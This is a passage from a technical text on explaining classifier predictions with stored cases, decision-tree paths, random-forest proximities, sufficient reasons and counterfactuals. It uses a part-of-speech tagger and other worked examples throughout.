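For a tagger, the nearest case with another label is probably more useful. In the *please man the boats* example, this is "plan", a noun at distance 0.45, while the winning case is "ship", a verb at 0.22. The reader can see how far apart the two distances are, and that "plan" differs from "man" in the following word while "ship" does not. For *faun*, the nearest case with another label is as near as the winners, which is a good reason to doubt the prediction. Showing this case is also the best protection against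 a one-sided selection, much as HYPO cited cases for the plaintiff to counter those it cited for the defendant.

Any of these cases may need commentary, because users may not see why a case is relevant, as Cunningham and Nugent (2009) note in *Gaining insight through Case-Based Explanation*. Doyle, in *A Knowledge-Light Mechanism for Explanation in Case-Based Reasoning*, therefore added generated text explaining why a case supports the prediction or, sometimes, in what respects it does not. Doctors treating bronchiolitis, a viral infection in young children, tried the system at a medical centre in California. Comments on how a case fails to support the prediction matter more for accuracy, because someone who has just been shown a similar patient may not think to look for the differences.

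### Untypical and mislabelled cases

Sometimes the nearest case looks like a poor precedent. Daelemans and colleagues studied such cases in their 1999 experiments, using a measure of how typical a case is of its label:

$$\text{typicality}=\frac{\text{average similarity to cases with the same label}}{\text{average similarity to cases with other labels}}$$

A value below 1 means that the case resembles the other labels more than its own. In the examples about whether a phrase belongs to the verb or the noun, "accuses Motorola of turnabout" scores 0.01. Its label is verb, because one accuses somebody *of* something, but phrases with "of" usually belong to the noun before them. The phrase does belong to the noun in "calls frenzy of legislating", which scores 94.53. Although the Motorola case is extremely untypical, it is the right precedent for a new sentence about someone accusing a bank of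 fraud.

Daelemans and colleagues looked at the stored cases that had served as nearest neighbours in their tests. In all four tasks, the untypical ones supported right decisions more often than wrong ones. But the classifier was right between 83% and 98% of the time, so almost any group of cases would mostly have supported right decisions. A decision based on an untypical neighbour could still be more likely to be wrong than one based on a typical neighbour.

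The deletion experiments are better evidence. Removing the least typical 1% of cases significantly reduced accuracy in pronunciation, part-of-speech tagging and finding noun phrases. In the fourth task, deciding where a phrase belongs, accuracy did not fall significantly until 5% were removed. Some of the deleted cases must therefore have improved accuracy, so an odd-looking precedent is not enough reason to dismiss a prediction.

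Some odd cases are mislabelled, however. Daelemans and colleagues attributed many of the least typical tagging cases to annotators' mistakes. Labels can also be open to dispute. When three experienced annotators rechecked a sample of the phrase examples, they agreed with the stored label 88.2% of the time when they saw only the four words, and 93.2% when they saw the whole sentence. None of the measures Daelemans and colleagues tried could reliably separate mistakes from useful exceptions.

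Displaying the stored cases helps the reader trace labelling errors. If the only nearest neighbour has the wrong label, the program copies that label to the new input, and the explanation shows the reader which case it came from. The reader can then correct the label, run the classifier again and see whether the output changes. A larger $k$ would let other cases outvote the mislabelled one, as Zavrel and Daelemans suggest, but they would also outvote rare cases whose labels are right.

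The program could also show how often each case had the same label as the other training cases for which it was the nearest neighbour, a measure used in the 1999 experiments. "Is one of strategy" scores 0.99, while "had yield during week" scores zero. Printing this score beside a neighbour would help a reader decide how closely to examine that neighbour, though a low score doesn't prove that its label is wrong.

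### Private data in the displayed cases

A displayed case is often somebody's record. In the Dublin data, it gives a person's weight and sex, how much they drank that evening, and whether they were over the limit. Even with the name removed, someone who was in the same pub might recognise them. *An Evaluation of the Usefulness of Explanation in a CBR System* (Walsh and Cunningham, 2006) describes a system that supports its advice on bronchiolitis with the cases of earlier patients, who are small children. The details that make a case convincing, such as an unusual combination of age and symptoms, are also the ones most likely to identify the child.

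The risk depends on what the features contain. The 1996 tagger stores parts of speech instead of words, so a displayed case reveals very little unless the program also prints the sentence it came from. Olifant stores the text, and the proposed source identifiers would let the user find the rest of it.

Hiding the neighbours does not solve the problem. Van den Bosch and colleagues trained IGTree, which cannot display individual cases, on 100 million tokens. Given the four preceding tokens each time, it correctly reproduced 80.0% of the next tokens in a sample of its training text. The mode that can display its neighbours reproduced 82.5%.

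## When the path and the nearest cases disagree

IGTree and IB1-IG start from the same stored cases and feature weights, but they sometimes give an input different labels. When they do, the path supports one label and the nearest case supports the other.

Suppose the tagger must label "man" in *they man the boats* and has only two cases in memory. Both cases are invented, but the weights in the column headings come from the 1996 tagger.

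| | Two words before (0.06) | Word before (0.22) | The word itself (0.82) | Word after (0.23) | Distance | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input: "man" in *they man the boats* | none | pronoun | noun or verb | article | | ? |
| Case P: "cook" in *he told the cook the truth* | verb | article | noun or verb | article | 0.28 | noun |
| Case N: "ship" in *they ship it daily* | none | pronoun | noun or verb | pronoun | 0.23 | verb |

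"Ship" differs from the input only in the following word, and "cook" differs in both preceding words. "Ship" is therefore nearer, and IB1-IG correctly labels "man" a verb. IGTree tests the word itself, which both cases match, and then the following word. Only "cook" has an article there, as the input does, so IGTree takes that branch and labels "man" a noun.

Both reports would be accurate. The path would read "noun or verb, followed by an article", and the list of neighbours would start with a verb. The conflict also depends on a tiny difference in weight between the preceding and following words. The 1997 gain ratios put the preceding word slightly ahead, so with them IGTree would test that word sooner and also reach "ship".

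### Cases out of reach

Once IGTree has followed a branch, it can't use any case with a different value on that feature, however similar the case is otherwise. A full search can still choose a case that differs on an important feature if its other features match well enough.

Four features can match or differ in 16 combinations, and IB1-IG can fall back on any of them in order of distance. A path checks the features in a fixed order, so it can end in only five ways, after matching none, one, two, three or all four. If every feature after the path ends counts as a mismatch, the five distances are 1.33, 0.51, 0.28, 0.06 and 0. None of these equals 0.23, the distance of "ship".

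A test can't exclude a nearer case if the test's weight is greater than the sum of all the weights after it. The tagger's first test meets this condition, since 0.82 is more than 0.23 + 0.22 + 0.06, and so does the third, since 0.22 is more than 0.06. The second doesn't, because 0.23 is less than 0.22 + 0.06. So this tagger's tests exclude a nearer case only when, as in the example, the nearest case on the branch differs in both preceding words and a case elsewhere differs only in the following word.

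IGTree stops at the first failed test, so it can also miss a nearer case on the branch it followed. In *please man the boats*, some of the 500 cases with an article after the word may also match the input on the word two places before. IB1-IG would rank these cases as nearer, but IGTree gives them no extra weight in choosing its default label.

### How often only one method is right

In 1999, Daelemans and colleagues compared the two methods on four language tasks. IB1-IG was more accurate on all of them. The gap was smallest in part-of-speech tagging, at 97.94% against 97.75%, and largest in deciding whether a phrase belongs to the verb or the noun, at 83.48% against 78.28%.

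To find out why, they compared the distances at which the two methods had classified the test cases. For IB1-IG, this was the distance to the nearest case. For IGTree, they used the feature weights to convert the depth of the path in an unpruned tree into a distance. The table gives their counts, and the percentages in the fourth column are calculated from these counts. The last two columns cover only the cases that IB1-IG got right and IGTree got wrong.

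| Task | Only IB1-IG right | Only IGTree right | Share of test cases with only one right | Average distance, IB1-IG and IGTree | IGTree's distance larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronunciation | 552 | 249 | 1.2% | 0.10 and 0.19 | 69% |
| Part-of-speech tagging | 524 | 440 | 0.9% | 0.27 and 0.40 | 90% |
| Phrase attachment | 184 | 111 | 12.3% | 0.06 and 0.07 | 55% |
| Finding noun phrases | 324 | 160 | 1.9% | 0.14 and 0.26 | 100% |

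Daelemans and colleagues conclude that in most of IGTree's avoidable errors, a closer case supported the right label but IGTree could not reach it. That fits the figures for tagging and noun phrases very well, but it fits phrase attachment less well, since in 45% of those errors IGTree's distance was no larger. The figures also don't show where the closer cases were. Converting depth into distance treats every feature after the end of the path as a mismatch, so a closer case might have been on another branch, or on the same branch but not examined.

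A closer case isn't always a better guide, either. In tagging, IGTree alone was right 440 times, and its average distance was larger in those cases too. Van den Bosch and Daelemans (2013) found in *Implicit Schemata and Categories in Memory-based Language Processing* that between 9% and 17% of the stored examples in four language tasks had a nearest neighbour with a different label. A full search also doesn't always beat a method that generalises. In *Exceptionality and Natural Language Learning*, Rotaru and Litman compared IB1-IG with a program that learns if-then rules, using 2,328 turns from phone conversations with a train information system. IB1-IG was better at recognising when callers were correcting the system, but not at predicting speech recognition errors.

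The percentages in the table understate how often the labels differed, because both methods can be wrong and still give different labels. Phrase attachment is the only task with just two labels, so two wrong answers must match, and 12.3% is the exact rate of disagreement. The evidence must differ more often than the labels do. Van den Bosch and Daelemans report that randomly deleting up to 80% of the phrase attachment cases, or 90% of the Dutch diminutives, does not significantly reduce accuracy. If many different sets of cases lead to much the same labels, two methods that agree on a label may well have reached it from different cases.

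Disagreement is still a useful warning that IGTree's label may be wrong. In phrase attachment, IGTree's label was wrong for 13% of test cases when the two methods agreed (275 of 2,095) and 62% when they disagreed (184 of 295). A program could flag disagreements for a person to check, but it would have to run the full search for the nearest examples every time. On the computer used in 1999, the tagging test took 18 seconds with IGTree and 6,416 seconds with IB1-IG.

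### Which cases belong to the path

When a tagger labels words with IGTree and finds the neighbours by a full search, it explains the label after the fact. In the example, it would label "man" a noun and then show a verb as the nearest precedent. That would be awkward, but the user would see the conflict. If the tagger searched only for neighbours labelled "noun", it would show "cook" and hide the nearer verb.

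Deleting stored cases shows which one each method's label depends on. Without "ship", IGTree still labels "man" a noun. Without "cook", the rebuilt tree has only a verb to base the label on, so the label changes. IB1-IG's label changes when "ship" is deleted but not when "cook" is.

The training cases under the node where the path ended gave that node its default label, so they are not an after-the-fact explanation. IGTree doesn't keep them, but anyone with the training file can recover them by selecting every case that has the values tested on the path. For *please man the boats*, this gives the 500 cases with an article after the word. That is too many to read, so a program could show the few that most resemble the input, as long as it also printed how many of the 500 were verbs and how many nouns, since all 500 counted equally towards the label.

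### Following the path, then searching

Another solution is to use the tree to narrow down the cases, then take the label from the nearest ones that remain. Daelemans, van den Bosch and Zavrel (1997) introduced this hybrid as TRIBL in *A Feature-Relevance Heuristic for Indexing and Compressing Large Case Bases*. Its tree tests only the features whose information gain is more than one standard deviation above the average.

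TRIBL was tested on five standard datasets where IGTree did significantly worse than an unweighted search, including tic-tac-toe positions and types of glass. It roughly matched the better methods on all of them except letter recognition, and on the chess data it beat every other method tested.

In the 1996 tagger, the threshold would be below 0.7, so the tree would test only the word itself. TRIBL would then compare all the cases with the same dictionary entry and choose "ship". Because the first test is safe, TRIBL would always find the same nearest cases as a full search with the same weights if the memory held at least one case with that entry.

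A later version, TRIBL2, has no fixed switching point and starts searching wherever the path fails. Olifant produced the "membrane was synthesized" explanation in this mode. TRIBL2 was also much faster than a full search. With 100 million training tokens, van den Bosch and colleagues measured 118 predictions a second for TRIBL2 and 739 for IGTree, while IB1-IG took nearly a second per prediction. All three were about equally accurate.

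TRIBL2 would still label "man" a noun in the example. It matches the word and the article, fails to match the pronoun, and then searches the cases below that node, where the only one is "cook". It can find nearer cases on the branch it followed but can't reach those on other branches. This helps explanation because its two reports can't contain conflicting evidence: every case it lists passed every test on the path, and those cases determine the label.

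However, the cases TRIBL2 lists may not be the nearest in memory. Suppose Olifant's training text contained "membrane was crystallized", and the program also split "crystallized" before "ized". This case would match three of the four tokens in "membrane was synthesized", one more than any of the 20 neighbours TRIBL2 found. TRIBL2 could not have listed this case, because it had already restricted the search to cases with "synthes" in the right place. Whether IB1-IG would have ranked it nearer depends on the weights. It would be more accurate to call the 20 cases "the nearest among those that passed the tests".

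### Cases that share a leaf in a random forest

In an ordinary decision tree, the evidence for an input's label is the training cases in the same leaf, or end node. A random forest takes a vote among many trees grown on random samples of the data. The input shares a leaf with different training cases in each tree, so using them as evidence requires a way to combine them.

The original measure comes from Leo Breiman, who developed random forests. *Making Sense of Random Forest Probabilities* (2018) defines the proximity of two cases as the share of trees in which they land in the same leaf. Two cases are therefore close if the forest's tests rarely separate them, and nobody has to design a separate similarity measure.

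Lin and Jeon later showed that a forest that predicts numbers is itself a kind of nearest-neighbour method. *Quantile Regression using Random Forest Proximities* (2024) sets out the result. The prediction for an input $x$ is a weighted average of the values $y_j$ of the training cases, with weights that depend on the input:

$$\hat{y}(x)=\sum_j w_j(x)\,y_j$$

Breiman's proximities differ from these weights because they don't account for how many cases share a leaf. For example, a forest might have three trees. In each of the first two, the input shares its leaf with only one stored case, the same verb both times. In the third, it shares its leaf with ten nouns. The forest classifies the input as a verb by two votes to one. Breiman's original measure gives the verb a proximity of 2/3 and each noun 1/3, so a vote weighted by proximity gives the nouns a total of 3.33 against 0.67 for the verb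 and reverses the decision.

*Geometry- and Accuracy-Preserving Random Forest Proximities* (2022) corrects this with a measure called RF-GAP. For a new input and $T$ trees, the weight of training case $j$ is

$$w_j(x)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{c_j(t)\,I_j(t)}{m_t(x)}$$

where $c_j(t)$ is the number of times case $j$ occurs in the random sample for tree $t$, $I_j(t)$ is 1 if the case is in the input's leaf and 0 otherwise, and $m_t(x)$ is the number of cases in that leaf, counting repeats. In the example, if no case is repeated, the verb gets 2/3 and each noun 1/30. The totals are then 2/3 and 1/3, the same as the forest's vote.

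To explain a prediction for a training case, RF-GAP uses only the trees whose samples left that case out. An older variant used only the trees whose samples left out both that case and the one it was being compared with. *Quantile Regression using Random Forest Proximities* warns that the older variant can introduce bias because it excludes the cases that produced the prediction.

The 2022 paper proves that its weights reproduce the forest's predictions exactly. For labels, this holds if every leaf contains only one label, or if each tree passes on the proportions of labels in its leaf. It can fail if each tree casts a single vote for the majority label in a mixed leaf. Suppose a word reaches a leaf with three verbs and two nouns in each of two trees, and a leaf with five nouns in a third. The trees choose "verb" by two to one, but the weights add up to 0.4 for verb and 0.6 for noun.

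When the weights do reproduce the vote, they provide a single list of stored cases for the whole decision, which a forest otherwise lacks. Because the weights add up to one, the program can print the displayed cases' share of the vote. If the top five carry only 8%, the reader knows that five examples are a poor summary. *Localized Uncertainty Quantification in Random Forests via Proximities* (2025) uses the same weights to estimate how uncertain individual predictions are.

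*Case-based Explainability for Random Forest* (2024) subtracts proximity from one to get a distance, then uses that distance to choose which cases to show, including typical examples, near cases with another label, and cases that differ noticeably from the input but have the same label. As with the drink-driving precedents, such cases may be instructive even if they had little weight in the decision.

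RF-GAP also computes its weights for a fixed set of trees. Cases that are not on the list influenced those trees, as they did the feature weights of IB1-IG, so deleting a case and regrowing the forest could change the prediction by more or less than the case's weight suggests.

### Small trees between opposing prototypes

TRIBL2 uses a tree to choose the cases, while the method in *Prototype-pairs Decomposition for Extracting Simple and Meaningful Rules* (Blachnik, Kordos and Dąbrowski, 2025) uses representative cases to choose a tree.

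The method handles problems with two labels. It first divides the training cases with each label into clusters and represents each cluster by a prototype. It then finds the nearest prototype of each label for every training case. Cases with the same pair of prototypes form a region, which should contain a piece of the boundary between the labels. The method removes regions that have too few cases or too uneven a mix of labels, reassigns their cases, and grows a shallow tree in each remaining region. To classify a new input, it chooses the pair with the smallest sum of squared distances to the input and applies that region's tree.

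Blachnik and colleagues compared their method with ordinary decision trees on six datasets. On the simplest, with two features and 5,300 cases, an ordinary tree reached 88.77% accuracy with an average depth of 8.92 and 237 leaves. Their method reached 88.75% with six regions and trees of depth three. Across the six datasets, the local trees were three to six tests deep and the ordinary ones about nine to ten. Their method was slightly less accurate on every dataset, by at most 1.3 percentage points.

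The paths are clearly shorter, which is what matters for explaining one decision, but the whole set of rules isn't always smaller. The 7 to 26 rules reported in the paper are averages per region. On the electricity data, 25 regions have about 26 rules each, or some 655 in total, compared with 550 for the ordinary tree. A full explanation also has to include the choice of region, which in the largest dataset means comparing distances over 54 features.

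The prototypes in these experiments are cluster averages, so they may not correspond to any real case. Readers can't look up where they came from, but they reveal less about individuals than a displayed record would. Averages make no sense for word classes such as pronoun and article, so a tagger would need real cases as prototypes. It would also need a method that handles more than two labels. Blachnik and colleagues describe their work as preliminary and plan to add this.

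Even here, an input may be closer to the positive prototype while the local tree labels it negative, because the tree can draw a more accurate boundary than distance to the two prototypes alone would give. The pair of prototypes explains why the program used that tree, but the reader has to look at the path to see why the input got its label.

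## Which features were enough for the decision

A decision-tree path and a nearest stored example usually contain more information than was needed to determine the label. The path may test a feature whose value made no difference to the label, and the example may match the input on features that could have been different without changing the label.

*On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) reprints a small textbook tree that predicts whether somebody will read a message. The tree first tests whether the message is long or short, then whether it starts a new thread or follows up an old one, and then whether the reader knows the author. The reader skips all long messages, reads all short ones that start a thread, and reads short follow-ups only from known authors. A short follow-up from a known author passes through all three tests. But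 the reader would also have read it if it had started a new thread, so "short" and "known author" were enough for the decision.

### Sufficient reasons and counterfactuals

Let $\kappa$ be the function that the classifier computes, $\mathbf{v}$ the input and $c=\kappa(\mathbf{v})$ its label. A set $X$ of features is a sufficient reason for the label if every input that agrees with $\mathbf{v}$ on those features gets the same label:

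$$\forall \mathbf{x}:\ \Big[\bigwedge_{i\in X}(x_i=v_i)\Big]\rightarrow \kappa(\mathbf{x})=c$$

A sufficient reason is minimal if no feature can be dropped from it without making it insufficient. Adding features to a sufficient reason keeps it sufficient, so to check that it is minimal, you only need to try dropping each feature on its own. A minimal reason isn't always the smallest one, because a different set with fewer features may also be sufficient.

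A counterfactual is an altered input that receives a different label. The most useful one is usually the closest to the original, found by minimising the distance $d(\mathbf{v},\mathbf{x})$ over all inputs $\mathbf{x}$ with $\kappa(\mathbf{x})\neq c$.

Every sufficient reason must include at least one of the features that a given counterfactual changes. Otherwise the counterfactual would match the input on every feature in the reason but have a different label, so the reason would not be sufficient. In the message example, making the message long changes the prediction, and so does making the author unknown. Each of these counterfactuals changes only one feature, so every sufficient reason must include both the message's length and whether its author is known.

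### Four tests where one value was enough

Consider a classifier with four features, each 0 or 1, that outputs 1 if any of them is 1. This is the logical "or" function. A tree that tests the features from first to last gives these results:

| Input | Tests on the path | Label | Values that were enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0,0,0) | 1 | 1 | the first |
| (0,1,0,0) | 2 | 1 | the second |
| (0,0,1,0) | 3 | 1 | the third |
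| (0,0,0,1) | 4 | 1 | the fourth |
| (0,0,0,0) | 4 | 0 | all four |

For (0,0,0,1), the path is "the first is 0, the second is 0, the third is 0, the fourth is 1". The fourth value alone is enough to determine the output. The nearest counterfactual changes that value to 0.

Testing the fourth feature first would shorten this path to one test, but some other input would then have the long path. Izza and colleagues prove that every exact tree for this function, meaning one that labels every input correctly, has such a path. Whichever feature the tree tests first, if its value is 1, the output must be 1 and the tree can stop. If its value is 0, the output depends on whether any of the remaining features is 1, which is the same problem with one feature fewer. This repeats until only one feature is left. The input whose only 1 is on that last feature passes through every test, although that one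 value was enough to determine the output. With $m$ features, its path is $m$ times as long as its smallest sufficient reason.

Pruning can't help either, because removing any of the tests would change some outputs. Izza and colleagues also show that a tree has no unnecessary tests only if each of its paths is a minimal sufficient reason, and argue that few functions have such a tree.

### Dropping one feature at a time

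The algorithm shortens a path by trying to drop each of the path's features in turn. Each time, it searches the tree from the root, following every branch at nodes that test a dropped feature and only the branches consistent with the path at other nodes. If the search can reach a different label, the algorithm restores the feature. Otherwise it leaves the feature out.

For (0,0,0,1), the algorithm drops the first feature and finds that both branches still lead to 1. The same happens when it then drops the second and the third. When it drops the fourth as well, the tree can output 0, so the algorithm restores the fourth feature and reports only that feature. The algorithm searches the tree at most once per feature.

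The result can depend on the order in which the algorithm tries to drop features. Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021), in *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees*, use a toy tree that separates Cattleya orchids from others. One plant has fragrant flowers, one or two leaves, large flowers and sympodial growth (new shoots rise from the base of old ones), and the tree tests all four features before classifying it as a Cattleya. If the algorithm drops fragrance first, it has to keep the other three features. If it drops the number of leaves first, it can also drop flower size, leaving only fragrance and growth. Both sets are minimal, even though they differ in size.

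The same method works for the part-of-speech tagger, although its features have many more values. To drop the word after "man" from the explanation, the program may have to check a branch for each of the 419 combinations of labels the next word can have, plus the default for values without a branch. A single odd stored case could create a branch to "noun", and the article would have to stay.

Sufficient reasons also recover information that pruning removed from the path. Pruning never changes the label of any input, so it can't change which sets of values are sufficient. In the pruned tree for *they man the boats*, the path ended at "followed by an article" because the branch for a preceding pronoun was gone. The branch for a preceding article was still there and leads to "noun", so the algorithm can't drop the preceding word. A good report would name the pronoun or add that the preceding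 word is not an article.

### How many tests are unnecessary in practice

Some tree-building programs are designed to produce trees that are easy to interpret. They search for an optimal sparse tree, which has the best possible balance between accuracy and a small number of leaves. Izza and colleagues examined four such trees from published papers and found that between 55% and 75% of the paths in each contained at least one unnecessary feature. The trees have only five to nine paths each, and 18 of the 29 paths in total contained an unnecessary feature.

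One of the four trees classifies positions in tic-tac-toe. Its longest path tests five squares. The centre, top left and bottom left have no X, and the bottom right and top right each have one. Izza and colleagues checked all eight combinations of X and no X in the first three squares, and the tree gave the same label every time, so the two right-hand corners were enough for its decision. Holding two corners doesn't decide a real game, however. This tree is 83% accurate, and a sufficient reason can't be more reliable than the classifier it describes.

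The larger experiment used 67 public datasets and two programs that learn trees. Interpretable AI (IAI), which aims to produce trees that people can understand, was limited to six tests per path. On average, 32.1% of the paths in its trees had unnecessary features, compared with 46.9% for an older program, Incremental Tree Induction (ITI). The share varied widely between datasets. IAI's tree for evaluating cars had unnecessary features on 86% of its paths, while its tree for recognising handwritten digits had none.

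In the IAI results printed in the paper, the average share of unnecessary features on an affected path ranged from 17% to 45%, depending on the dataset. The highest share on any single path was 80%, in the tree for evaluating cars. These paths have at most six tests, so on average only one or two are unnecessary, which is little burden for the reader. The paper also reports that the affected paths cover 20.1% of all possible inputs for IAI and 37.7% for ITI. Real inputs are not spread evenly over the possible ones, so a user could encounter these paths more or less often.

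Deep trees benefit much more. In an ITI tree for thyroid data, five or six features were enough for a path with 40 tests. In a tree for another dataset, nine were enough for a path with 48. Some of that difference arises because ITI can test the same feature several times on one path. Even so, many people who wouldn't read 40 tests would read conditions on five features. Removing the unnecessary features took an average of 0.06 seconds for a whole IAI tree, compared with 70 seconds to train it.

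### 482 billion reasons for one label

A single classification can have many minimal sufficient reasons, though a short one may seem to be the only one. Audemard and colleagues trained decision trees on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and counted the minimal sufficient reasons for individual images. One image had 482,185,073,664. The paper prints two of them, which differ on many pixels.

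Such numbers arise because choices multiply. Suppose there were twelve separate groups of ten pixels, and changing all ten pixels in any one group would change the label. A sufficient reason would need at least one pixel from each group, and each of the $10^{12}$ ways to choose exactly one per group would be a minimal reason.

The number depends heavily on the data. The table gives the median figures for three of the datasets. A necessary feature appears in every minimal sufficient reason for an input, and a relevant feature appears in at least one.

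| Dataset | Yes-or-no features in the tree | Minimal sufficient reasons | Features in the reason found | Necessary features | Relevant features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 46 | 16 | 6 | 3 | 16 |
| Spam | 265 | 15,712 | 15 | 9 | 68 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 268 | 7,392,384 | 22 | 9 | 91 |

For a typical digit, the algorithm reports about 22 pixels, and more than half of them could have been replaced by others. A user who sees only one reason can't tell which pixels those are. Printing the necessary features separately solves this, and Audemard and colleagues show that the program can find them quickly without listing all the reasons. In the orchid example, sympodial growth is necessary, while the other three features are only relevant.

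They also calculate the share of all minimal reasons that include a given feature. For the orchid, this share is 1 for sympodial growth and 1/2 for each of the other features. Plotting the shares for a digit produces a heat map. The map summarises the reasons fairly, but its darkest pixels may not together form a sufficient reason. The shares also differ from feature scores such as SHAP, which divide a prediction's numerical value among the features.

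Another way to narrow the choice is to accept only the smallest reasons. Most inputs in most of the datasets had fewer than ten of these, although some digits had more than 10,000. Finding a smallest reason is NP-hard, which means no known method stays fast on all large problems. But the simple method of dropping one feature at a time found reasons of the same median size as the smallest in 11 of the 12 datasets with printed results, and in the twelfth the median was 14 features instead of 13.

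The question of why the input did *not* get another label has far fewer answers. For each path to another label, the program lists the features on which the input conflicts with that path, then discards any list that contains a shorter one. Each remaining list is a minimal set of features that would have to change. There are at most as many lists as paths to other labels. The digits 4 and 9, which had millions of sufficient reasons, had a median of 61 such lists, and the median length was two pixels.

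### Which features mattered in a nearest-neighbour decision

A displayed neighbour does not show which of its similarities mattered. In *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors*, Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2026) make this point about data with hundreds or thousands of features. They trained a classifier to label images of the digits 4 and 9 by the single nearest stored image. It correctly labelled one test image as a 4 because the nearest stored image was a 4. A reader shown the two images side by side would have to compare 784 pixels. The smallest change that flips the label (the closest counterfactual) alters 13 of those pixels, after which the nearest neighbour is a 9.

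The tagger's example *please man the boats*, with its three stored cases, is small enough to work out by hand. The nearest case was the verb "ship", which matched "man" on three of four features, and the only noun was "plan". Barceló and colleagues prove that, for classifiers with a single nearest neighbour, the following method correctly tests whether a chosen set of values is enough. One keeps the chosen values, copies all the others from a stored case with a different label, and classifies the result. If the label stays the same for every such case, the chosen values are enough.

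It works because copying the other values from "plan" gives "plan" the best possible chance of being the nearest case. Each copied value that used to differ reduces the input's distance to "plan" by the full weight of that feature, and it can't reduce the distance to any other case by more. The argument also holds for the tagger's weighted distance, since each feature adds to the distance separately.

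| Values kept from the input | Distance to "ship" (verb) | Distance to "plan" (noun) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word after | 0.22 | 0.23 | verb |
| The word before | 0.45 | 0.22 | noun |
| The word itself | 0.45 | 0 | noun |
| Everything except the word after | 0.45 | 0.22 | noun |

In this tiny memory, the article after "man" is enough to classify it as a verb, and no set of features is enough without it. "Man" and "ship" also match on two other features, but these were irrelevant because "plan" has the same values for them. The nearest counterfactual replaces the article with a preposition.

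The margin is only 0.01. With the gain ratios from the 1997 experiment, the word before has a weight of 0.23 and the word after has 0.21. The distances in the first row then become 0.23 and 0.21, so the label changes to noun. The article is no longer enough, and both neighbouring words are needed. The original input still has the same label and the same nearest case, so someone looking only at the list of neighbours would not notice the change.

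A value can be necessary even when no neighbour shares it. Olifant predicted "by" after "membrane was synthesized" from 20 stored cases that matched only "synthesized", and some of those cases had other labels. Replacing "membrane was" with the two tokens from a case with another label would create an exact match. Olifant would then predict that case's label, unless the same four tokens had also occurred at least as often with a different one. All the evidence for "by" came from matching "synthesized", but the prediction also depended on there being no better match that included the earlier words.

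### How hard these explanations are to compute

With four features there are only 16 sets, so a tagger's program can check them all. With hundreds of features that is impossible, and whether a faster method exists depends on how the classifier measures distance. Barceló and colleagues studied three measures. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two points. $\ell_1$ distance adds up the differences on each feature. Hamming distance counts mismatches between features that are 0 or 1, and is the closest to the tagger's measure. In the table, "fast" means the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the data, and "hard" means nobody knows a method that fast and most researchers believe none exists. The number of neighbours, $k$, is always odd.

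| Task | Euclidean | $\ell_1$ | Hamming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the nearest counterfactual | fast for any fixed $k$ | hard | hard |
| Check a sufficient reason, or find a minimal one | fast for any fixed $k$ | fast for $k=1$, hard from $k=3$ | fast for $k=1$, hard from $k=3$ |
| Find a smallest sufficient reason | hard | hard | hard |

Euclidean distance is easier because the points equally far from two stored cases form a flat surface, so flat surfaces bound the region in which a given group of neighbours decides the label. Standard optimisation methods can find the nearest point in such a region. The program has to repeat this search for every group that could decide the label, and the number of groups rises steeply with $k$. Barceló and colleagues give strong evidence that this growth can't be avoided for counterfactuals.

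With $\ell_1$ distance, finding the nearest counterfactual is hard even if the memory contains just one case of each label. Changing a feature adds a certain distance from the original input and brings the input a certain amount closer to the other case. Choosing the best features to change is therefore like the knapsack problem of packing the most valuable items without exceeding a weight limit.

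Checking a sufficient reason becomes hard when the classifier uses three neighbours instead of one. With one neighbour, the best way to try to change the label is to copy a stored case. This shortcut fails with three, because the altered input must be close to at least two cases with the other label, and moving it towards one may move it away from another.

These results don't transfer exactly to TiMBL, where several cases can vote even with $k=1$. Barceló and colleagues assume that a single case determines the label, and they settle ties in favour of one fixed label. They also assume only two labels. With a single neighbour, this restriction makes no difference, because one can merge all the other labels into one. They leave open whether counterfactuals stay fast to compute with more neighbours and many labels.

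"Hard" describes the worst case, and many real problems are easier. Barceló and colleagues used general-purpose solvers to find counterfactuals for MNIST images and random data, always with a single nearest neighbour. They report that even the hard problems took under two minutes on a laptop from 2020, with hundreds of features and thousands of stored cases, although elsewhere they put the practical limit at about a thousand cases. A tagger with two million stored cases far exceeds both figures, but it has so few features that it doesn't need a solver.

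### What the program read and what was enough

One objection to shortening a path is that the program ran all the tests. For (0,0,0,1), it read three zeros before it reached the 1. "The fourth value is 1" correctly explains the function's output, but it leaves out the three earlier tests.

Whether the full path or the shorter explanation is better depends on why someone is asking. Another of the four optimal sparse trees predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. For a 20-year-old with two earlier offences and no juvenile crimes, it tests the number of earlier offences, then age, then juvenile crimes, then earlier offences again, and predicts yes. Izza and colleagues show that the test for juvenile crimes was unnecessary. If the defendant wants to know whether the clean juvenile record helped, the shorter explanation correctly shows that it made no difference. But if the law forbids the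 program to use juvenile records, only the full path shows that the program used them.

The distinction is sharper when the sufficient features are not on the path. For a position with an X in all four corners and none in the centre, the tic-tac-toe tree tests only the centre, the top left and the bottom left before returning its label. The two right-hand corners would also have been enough, as in the earlier example, but the tree never tested them, so "because of the right-hand corners" would be a false account of the computation. Izza and colleagues exclude such reasons by considering only features on the path. This keeps the explanation closer to what happened, but it means that two trees with identical outputs can again have different explanations.

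The training counts for a full path also don't carry over to a shortened one. Say a path ends at a leaf with 90 training cases, all of them verbs. A shorter reason covers more inputs, and these may end at several different leaves, some with much weaker support, so printing "90 out of 90" next to it would be misleading.

Izza and colleagues reply that unnecessary tests could distract a physician from the symptoms that matter. They also argue that decision trees should not count as interpretable if interpretability means having short explanations. Their conclusion depends heavily on that condition, and a path of six tests with one too many is still short enough for anyone to check by hand. Their argument is much stronger for the path with 40 tests. In either case, the program can print the whole path and mark the tests it could have skipped, which keeps the record complete and takes a fraction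 of a second.

### Inputs that never occur

The other objection is that "every input" in the definition includes unrealistic images. A set of pixels is sufficient only if the label stays the same however the rest of the image is filled in, and nearly all the ways of filling it in look like random noise. A pixel may therefore have to stay in the explanation only because of images that nobody will ever draw. Counterfactuals have a similar weakness, because the search for the smallest change to a 4 that changes its label does not require the result to look like something a person would write.

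The problem also affects ordinary tables of data. Audemard and colleagues let the learning program turn numbers into yes-or-no features, such as "over 25" and "over 40" for a person's age. Their definitions treat these features as independent, so the possible inputs include people who are over 40 but not over 25. Some explanations may need to contain both features just to rule those people out, and such impossible combinations may partly explain some of the very large counts.

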